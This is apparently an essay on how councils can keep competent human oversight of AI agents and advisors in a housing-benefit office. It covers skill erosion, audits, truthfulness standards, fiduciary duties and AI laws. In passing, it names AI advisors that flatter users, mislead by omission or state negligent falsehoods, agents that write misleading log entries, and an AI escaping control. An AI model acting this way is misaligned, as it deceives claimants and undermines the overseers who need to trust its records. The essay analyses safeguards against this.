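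In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), people who used AI finished a coding task about two minutes sooner than those who worked without it, a difference that could be due to chance. On a quiz straight afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was widest on debugging questions. People without AI had made more mistakes during the task, and Shen and Tamkin suspect that fixing those mistakes taught them to debug.

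How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. Four people delegated everything and finished fastest, but those who relied on the AI this heavily, or had it do their debugging, averaged below 40% on the quiz. Seven asked it only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves. They were in the groups that averaged 65% or more, and were faster than everyone except those who delegated. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so perhaps the better learners asked better questions.

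sicpers.info's *Opinionated Read* criticises the experiment on several grounds. The quiz came minutes after the task, so it can't show what anyone remembered a week later. The paper doesn't describe the coding platform or the AI's instructions well enough for others to repeat the work. And among developers with one to three years of Python experience, the AI users finished much faster and didn't score significantly worse. That last point is weaker than it looks, because a subgroup of such a small sample could easily hide a real difference. The point about memory is stronger, and Anthropic concedes it.

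Yao (2026) argues in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that a programmer who lets AI replace practice and one who uses it to support practice can produce the same output with its help, so an employer can't tell them apart by looking at the work. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site that doesn't enforce any ban on AI, from 2018 to 2025, and looked at who qualified for two international competitions that do ban it. The results fit the idea that those competitions admitted people who practised and screened out people who delegated the work to AI.

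A third problem, misplaced confidence, can accompany either of the others. A caseworker who knows she is out of practice can ask a colleague, but one who hasn't noticed will approve the advisor's answer and feel that she has checked it. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites research by Joyner and colleagues suggesting that people may not notice their own decline, but some experiments find that AI users know they have learned less.

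### Doing a task and judging an AI

Most of these experiments measured whether people could do a task, or answer questions about it, without AI. Reviewers of an AI-run system need a slightly different ability, which is to judge an AI's explanation. No study seems to have tested whether long reliance on AI makes people worse at that. Shen and Tamkin's aim was the closest, because they chose debugging, code reading and concepts as the skills people need to oversee AI. But their quiz covered the library, and nobody had to judge whether an AI's account of some code was true.

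An experiment with 27 radiologists, which Sánchez also reviews, tested whether experience protects people from bad advice. Dratsch and colleagues showed them mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the very experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Expertise helped a good deal, but even the very experienced got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Real systems make far fewer mistakes, and these suggestions came without explanations that the radiologists could evaluate.

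One could test directly whether relying on an AI advisor erodes the ability to recognize false explanations. Half of a group of caseworkers would use an advisor for a year while the other half worked without one. Both halves would then read the same explanations of refusals, some false, and say which they would reject.

Skilled people can also miss faults that show up only across many cases. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked 38,455 hospital stays, the model had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. The doctors knew what sepsis was, but they saw one alert at a time. A housing office likewise needs caseworkers who can recognise an error and somebody who counts errors across cases.

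### Fewer juniors now, fewer reviewers later

People become senior reviewers by doing junior work, which is the work AI takes over most easily. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* describes a skill pipeline problem in software, in which companies hire fewer beginners and those they do hire learn less. The shortage of senior developers appears only when those beginners would have become senior, around 2030 to 2035 for people who started in 2025.

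The delay is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose the councils of one region employ 100 senior reviewers, and 10% leave each year. The councils hire 20 junior caseworkers a year, and after five years half of them become reviewers, which replaces the ten who left. Then AI agents take over routine claims, and from year 1 the councils hire only four juniors a year. The number of reviewers at the end of each year is

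0.9 × last year's reviewers + ½ × the juniors hired five years earlier.

| End of year | Hiring stays at four | Hiring returns to 20 in year 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 67 | 67 |
| 15 | 48 | 48 |
| 20 | 36 | 69 |
| 25 | 30 | 82 |

For five years the councils save money and lose no reviewers. If they notice the problem in year 10 and reverse the policy at once, the number of reviewers still falls for another five years. If they never reverse it, the number gradually falls towards 20.

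Poorer learning would also reduce the number of competent reviewers. If juniors who train with AI are half as likely to become competent reviewers, even 20 hires a year would eventually sustain only 50 reviewers, and four hires a year would sustain ten.

The model leaves out ways people adapt, such as raising pay to bring back retired reviewers. The region may also need fewer reviewers. Reworking 200 sampled claims a month at half an hour each takes 100 hours, less than one full-time job. But a handful of reviewers would see few unusual claims, and the councillor would have nobody else to ask when those reviewers were wrong.

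Nobody knows how far reliance on AI has eroded expertise. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that records of AI use show people applying expertise they already have, but not whether anyone is acquiring more. Fan claims only that current data can't settle whether AI has eroded skill across a population.

### Reasons to worry less

People have given up many skills without harm. A participant in *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024) compared AI assistants to calculators, and few people regret being slow at long division. Giving up some vigilance can be worthwhile even when the tool makes mistakes. In one experiment, ten breast-screening readers caught a median of 71% of a set of cancers unaided, but only 39% when they used an AI that had missed those cancers. Yet in a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, reading with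 AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard two readers, and cancers that appeared between screenings did not increase.

This reply works best where failures eventually come to light, as a missed cancer usually does. A calculator is safe partly because anyone can check it against another one. But when the housing office mistakenly pays the man on £2,000 a month, nobody hears from him, so the error can go unnoticed. Fan also observes that societies have recovered from earlier technological change by forming new skills, so those precedents are less reassuring if AI interferes with learning itself.

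Another reply is that reviewing is a separate skill that people can learn directly. Editors improve novels they couldn't have written, and a reviewer may not need to be quick at working out claims. Some of that skill can surely be taught, such as asking for the log or checking a sum. But someone who has never handled back pay might ask for the log, read it carefully and see nothing wrong with a three-month average. The evidence on short courses is not encouraging either. In one trial, 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them advice with deliberate errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

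The most hopeful reply is that AI could train experts faster. Harvard physics students learned more from a well-designed AI tutor than in class. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described taking on work that had been beyond them. Some had learned new skills from the AI and also written down what they knew so that it could do better work. These are self-reports, though, and the less experienced doctors in Norway didn't keep the improvement that AI gave them. But the doctors' system only pointed at suspicious spots, and a tutor that made trainees find the growth first might teach them more.

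Employers would have to allow time for this, since the developers who delegated everything finished first. They would also have to hire somebody to teach. In the invented region, cutting the training from five years to three would bring new reviewers sooner once hiring recovered. But with only four juniors a year, the region would end up with at most 40 reviewers even if every junior qualified.

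## What arrangements would make AI advisors worth relying on?

The harm from hiring fewer junior caseworkers appears only years later, so their training will probably survive only if the council makes it hard to cut. The council could set a minimum number of junior posts and guarantee the people in them real work. If the office decides 5,000 claims a month, for example, caseworkers could decide every tenth one from scratch before seeing the agents' conclusions. At half an hour a claim, that would take 250 hours a month, or nearly two full-time jobs. Juniors would have ordinary claims to learn on, and the city could regularly check both the agents and the advisor against the caseworkers' decisions.

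The council would also have to protect caseworkers who report that the agents are wrong, because those reports make trouble for the department that employs them. Nobody has tested whether one claim in ten is enough practice, and the studies of doctors who use AI disagree about how much skill they lose. The most likely failure is that caseworkers keep their posts but stop doing the work themselves. One who is behind on her files may copy the agents' figure, which is only a click away. The council could check for this by slipping in old files whose errors it already knows.

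### Records and readable rules

Caseworkers and advisors need records to explain why refusals are rising. The EU's right to an explanation belongs to the claimant, so the councillor needs her own right to see the payments the agents read, the calculations they ran and the instructions they followed. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to revise their report substantially once they had more complete records. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep logs, and will require those who use the systems to store the logs for at least six months. But it doesn't entitle a councillor to see them, and the log of a refusal in December could be deleted by July.

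Access to the records can be inadequate even if the city grants it. The agents may write misleading entries, so a separate program should keep the records. Benefit files are also private, and removing names isn't enough in a small town, where a household with seven children and £900 of back pay may be easy to recognise. The city might therefore let the councillor read the files only on its own computers. Then the only AI that could help her read them would be one the city picked.

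A city can also reduce how much needs explaining by letting AI read the payslips but having a short, ordinary program apply the policy. A rule that important systems must stay simple is hard to enforce if "simple" means a short policy, but the council could define it by a test. For example, caseworkers with the file, the policy and a calculator must reach the office's answer on at least 95 of 100 random claims, taking at most 20 minutes per claim. The office would have failed on the warehouse worker's claim, because a caseworker who followed the policy would have calculated £1,600.

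Simple rules can be unfair. A rule that counts only the latest month's pay is easy to follow, but it would have refused her on £2,500. Simplifying the rule can also move the complexity into a step that AI still handles, such as deciding which month a payment belongs to. And people who can follow a rule may still miss its mistakes, as the apartment-price experiments showed. But the usual objection that a simpler institution will lose to faster competitors is weak here, because claimants can't take their claims to another city, though it would be stronger for a bank.

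### Testing what advisors say

Readable rules don't help a claimant whose advisor misreports them. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) propose judging AI by whether its statements are true, not by whether it believes them. Otherwise, an AI rewarded for saying something false could pass a test of honesty by coming to believe it. Since no AI can be right about everything, they suggest a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false.

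If the advisor has the warehouse worker's payslips and wrongly tells her that her wages went up, that is a negligent falsehood. She wouldn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive her or that she lost money as a result.

Evans and colleagues describe two kinds of body that could enforce such a standard. A certifier would examine an advisor before the city deployed it, for instance by testing it on old claims that caseworkers had already worked out. An adjudicator would rule on particular answers when someone challenged them. The certifier needs full access to the advisor and some guarantee that the supplier won't swap in a different model later. The adjudicator needs recorded conversations, and few people would bring it cases about overpayments. Evans and colleagues therefore also suggest organisations that look for falsehoods in deployed systems, as consumer groups test products. Testers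 could pose as claimants and ask the city's advisor about refusals whose causes they know.

A fairly small test can rule out frequent falsehoods. An advisor that made a negligent false statement in 2% of its answers would get through 150 sampled answers without one only

0.98^150 ≈ 5%

of the time. But if only one question in a thousand involves back pay, 150 random questions will probably include none.

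An advisor can also meet a standard of truthfulness and still mislead by omission. "The office calculated your income as £1,900, which is over the limit" is true, but a worker who hears only that may never appeal. Forethought lists some tests that would catch this. Evaluators could quiz people on a subject after they had talked to the AI about it. If they did worse than people who hadn't, the AI would be misleading them, even if each sentence was accurate. Evaluators could also check whether the AI tells different audiences contradictory things. The city's advisor may reasonably use different words with a claimant and with the head of housing, but it should give both the same cause for the same refusal.

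Evans and colleagues worry most about who decides what is true. They mention a health agency that wanted its AI to tell people in mid-2020 that COVID-19 was airborne, which was hard to verify then. An adjudicator that treated official guidance as the truth might have penalised the AI for being right, and one that accepted the city's reading of its policy would likewise punish an advisor for calling the averaging a mistake. Evans and colleagues suggest that adjudicators shouldn't rely heavily on precedent, and that AI should be free to propose unpopular theories as long as it presents them as theories. They also want small experiments in narrow fields first, because they expect to have overlooked things. Housing benefit would be a good candidate, since payslips and a written policy settle many of the questions.

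### Checkers with different politics

Shulman wanted political rivals to train their own models and compare the answers. Forethought also suggests a cheaper version, in which people with different affiliations check the same AI. In the city, each party on the council could appoint an evaluator, with all evaluators given the same access to the advisor.

Suppose two evaluators from opposing sides check an advisor, and each misses a slant towards its own side 40% of the time and a slant towards the other side 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, a slanted advisor passes both only 4% of the time, compared with 40% if only the evaluator from the side it favours checks it. Requiring both to approve also makes a fair advisor a little more likely to fail. If each evaluator wrongly rejects 5% of fair advisors, about 90% will pass both.

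This helps much less with mistakes that have nothing to do with politics. If each evaluator has an 80% chance of overlooking the averaging and their errors are independent, both will overlook it 64% of the time. The chance is higher if they use similar AI for checking. An opposition party might also reject a fair advisor because it expects to gain from a dispute about housing. The council could limit the damage by publishing both reports and not requiring both evaluators to approve.

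### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers and financial trustees owe their clients loyalty as well as honesty. *AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and Surden, 2020) applies this idea to AI, calling a system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones visible and puts users' interests first. It discusses ways to encourage loyalty, from market pressure to strong regulation.

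Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, examines what such a duty would require of the companies behind AI assistants. A fiduciary is someone who has power over another person's important interests and has undertaken to use it for that person. Lange argues that a company undertakes this when it designs an assistant to present itself as attentive to the user and to invite the user to rely on it. Courts have often held people to such undertakings even when a contract disclaimed them, so a disclaimer in the terms of use might not remove the duty.

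Lange's fiduciary can breach the duty without harming anyone. A trustee who puts trust money into her own business is in breach even if the investment does well, because nobody can rely on a judgment made under such a conflict. This standard would help the warehouse worker, who might never learn that a paid appeals firm had influenced her advisor and so could never show how it harmed her.

In Lange's account, the duties fall on whoever controls the relevant choices. The developer trains the city's advisor, but the city writes its instructions, and the worker is contesting the city's own decision. Fiduciaries must remove such a conflict of interest if they can. If they can't, they must keep it from affecting their judgment, and if that fails, they must stop the activity. The city could remove the conflict by letting a tenants' charity write the instructions. It could try to contain the conflict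 by having staff outside the housing department write them and record their reasons. If neither works, it should take the advisor off its website and link to someone else's.

The duty might not reach the people who need it most, because it arises from reliance that builds up over time. A councillor who has confided in the same assistant for months would be covered, but a claimant who uses a chatbot once might not be. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) describes a legal approach that could fill the gap, a general duty of loyalty combined with specific rules for particular settings. One rule might require benefit advisors, from the first conversation, to tell every refused claimant about the free appeal and its deadline. Specific rules are also needed because developers would have to turn the general duty into an objective that a machine can optimise,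 and that objective is a proxy for the user's interests that can go wrong as approval did.

Other duties on Lange's list would especially help the councillor. Companies would have to give notice before they changed a model, so she would know when her advisor's track record no longer applied. They would also have to watch for harms that build up too slowly for users to notice. That requires watching users closely, as Lange concedes, and the councillor might not want the supplier to see her drafting a motion against the housing office.

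Legal scholars have objected to similar duties for online platforms, arguing that the conflict is built into the business, that courts can't enforce loyalty across millions of users, and that the label could displace stronger regulation. Lange narrows the proposal to long-term assistants partly to avoid these objections. Loyalty to users also doesn't ensure loyalty to the public. An advisor perfectly loyal to the man on £2,000 a month has no reason to tell the city that it is overpaying him. One loyal to the councillor might help her get re-elected by defending the office she campaigned for.

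### What the law covers in October 2026

Lawmakers have recently passed several laws on checking AI, mostly to prevent disasters.

| Law | Main requirement | Does anyone have to check advice to the public? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly outside audits of the largest developers from 2028 | No, only their handling of catastrophic risk |
| California SB 813 | State criteria for independent verifiers by 2028 | No, but a supplier could volunteer its advisor |
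| California AB 1405 | A public register of AI auditors by 2029 | No, it regulates the auditors |
| EU AI Act | Duties for high-risk systems, including those that decide benefits, from December 2027 | No, though chatbots must disclose that they are AI |

According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the Illinois act applies to developers with revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and only if it has certain causes, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or an AI that escapes control. An advisor that misled every benefit claimant in Chicago would not meet this definition. The developer hires the auditor, but the auditor must be independent. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the auditor must also get access to all the materials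 it needs, a right that evaluators of advisors don't have. DLA Piper also mentions a draft federal bill that would license verifiers for the largest developers, and a Virginia law that orders a study of the idea.

California's SB 813 has a broader scope, but it doesn't require companies to hire a verifier. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) refers to the risks of an AI system without limiting them to catastrophes, so a verifier could presumably assess how often an advisor misleads people. Verifiers may take money from the company they assess, as rating agencies did, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. A company could still choose a more lenient verifier the next year. Companies will have some reason to want a good report, because courts may consider an audit when someone sues over harm from an AI.

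AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking a job with a company while they are auditing it, lets the public report misconduct, and forbids auditing firms to punish employees who blow the whistle, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The Illinois act similarly protects whistleblowers at AI developers. Neither law protects a caseworker who tells the council that its agents are wrong.

If the city were in the EU, the AI Act would class the housing office's agents as high-risk, but probably not an advisor that only explains their decisions. The Act's ban on manipulative AI also applies to advisors, but only when the manipulation does significant harm, and an incomplete explanation is unlikely to qualify. California may soon have more rules for advisors, since its legislature also passed bills on chatbots and consumer-facing AI in its 2026 session, but those bills still needed the governor's signature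 in early September, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026).

### Who would pay

If no law makes companies build trustworthy advisors, a government could provide one. Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024) proposes a non-partisan agency that uses the best available AI to advise on policy. The agency would be modelled on the Congressional Budget Office, which the US Congress set up in the 1970s to depend less on budget figures from the president's staff. A group of cities could share a similar office so that councillors would no longer depend on the housing department's own AI. Forethought recommends starting early, because people agree more easily to trust a method before they know which side its answers will favour.

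Public ownership doesn't make an advisor accurate. New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in 2023, and in March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that it had wrongly said landlords didn't have to accept tenants with housing vouchers. Citizens Advice, a British charity, has been more cautious with Caddy, an assistant it tested with its own advisers. Caddy drafts an answer, and a supervisor approves it before the adviser uses it. This keeps a competent person between the AI and the claimant, but it requires enough supervisors to read the drafts. A public advisor would probably run on a company's model. Public ownership would reduce the incentive to make it flatter users or sell them things, but it could still treat averaging as normal.

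Users could pay instead, as investors once paid for ratings. That would remove advertisers, but it would leave out claimants who can't afford a subscription. Users would also pay only for what they want, which is usually an answer. Suppose the averaging wrongly refuses 300 people a year and costs each of them £1,000. If a review that got the fault fixed cost £30,000, it would be worth ten times its price. But the warehouse worker's advisor can win her appeal for pennies, and once she has her money she gains little from the review. Good advisors could even delay the repair, because the claimants with the strongest complaints would get paid one by one and stop complaining.

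The city can't be relied on to pay either, since correcting the wrongful refusals would cost it £300,000 a year. The council could require the money in advance, as a levy on what the city spends on its agents. A 2% levy on a £2 million annual contract would raise £40,000, more than the review would cost. Statewide oversight costs far more. Officials told the California Senate Appropriations Committee in 2025 that an earlier draft of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year for a register of auditors, without funding any audits.

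### Would people listen?

Even Goldhaber, who hopes that AI advisors could help humanity avoid catastrophe, expects the average user to go on preferring flattery. He also expects "truth-washing", in which many groups claim to offer truthful AI and users can't tell which ones do. The preference for flattery may be weaker than it sounds, since people in Meta's study of human ratings chose the less agreeable answer nearly half the time. But those people were rating other people's conversations or passing the time on a website. A councillor whose reputation depends on the housing office may mind disagreement much more.

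Evans and colleagues point out that users needn't demand truthful AI if a gatekeeper does. An app store could admit only certified advisors, and most customers would never notice. The city is a gatekeeper too, because many claimants will use whatever advisor is on its website. However, a certified advisor will sometimes contradict what much of its audience believes, and those people may then stop trusting the certificate. When Fox News called the 2020 election for Joe Biden, it lost the trust of some of Donald Trump's supporters. Evans and colleagues suggest a strict standard for advisors that mostly avoid controversy and a looser one for those that comment on it. A councillor might then accept an advisor's list of 550 wrong decisions, certified under the strict standard, even if she would ignore its opinion of the automated office.

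People can also keep asking until some advisor agrees with them. If each of three advisors has an independent 10% chance of wrongly telling a claimant that she has a good case, the chance that at least one does is 27%. The wrong advice does little harm, because a caseworker will reject a hopeless appeal in half an hour. But no one does the same check when a councillor finds an advisor that rates her housing office well. The council could decide at the start of each year which advisor's error counts it will use, and require the committee to reply in writing whenever the count passes 2% of claims. The majority could still repeal that rule if the figures became embarrassing, but it would have to vote to do so in a public meeting.
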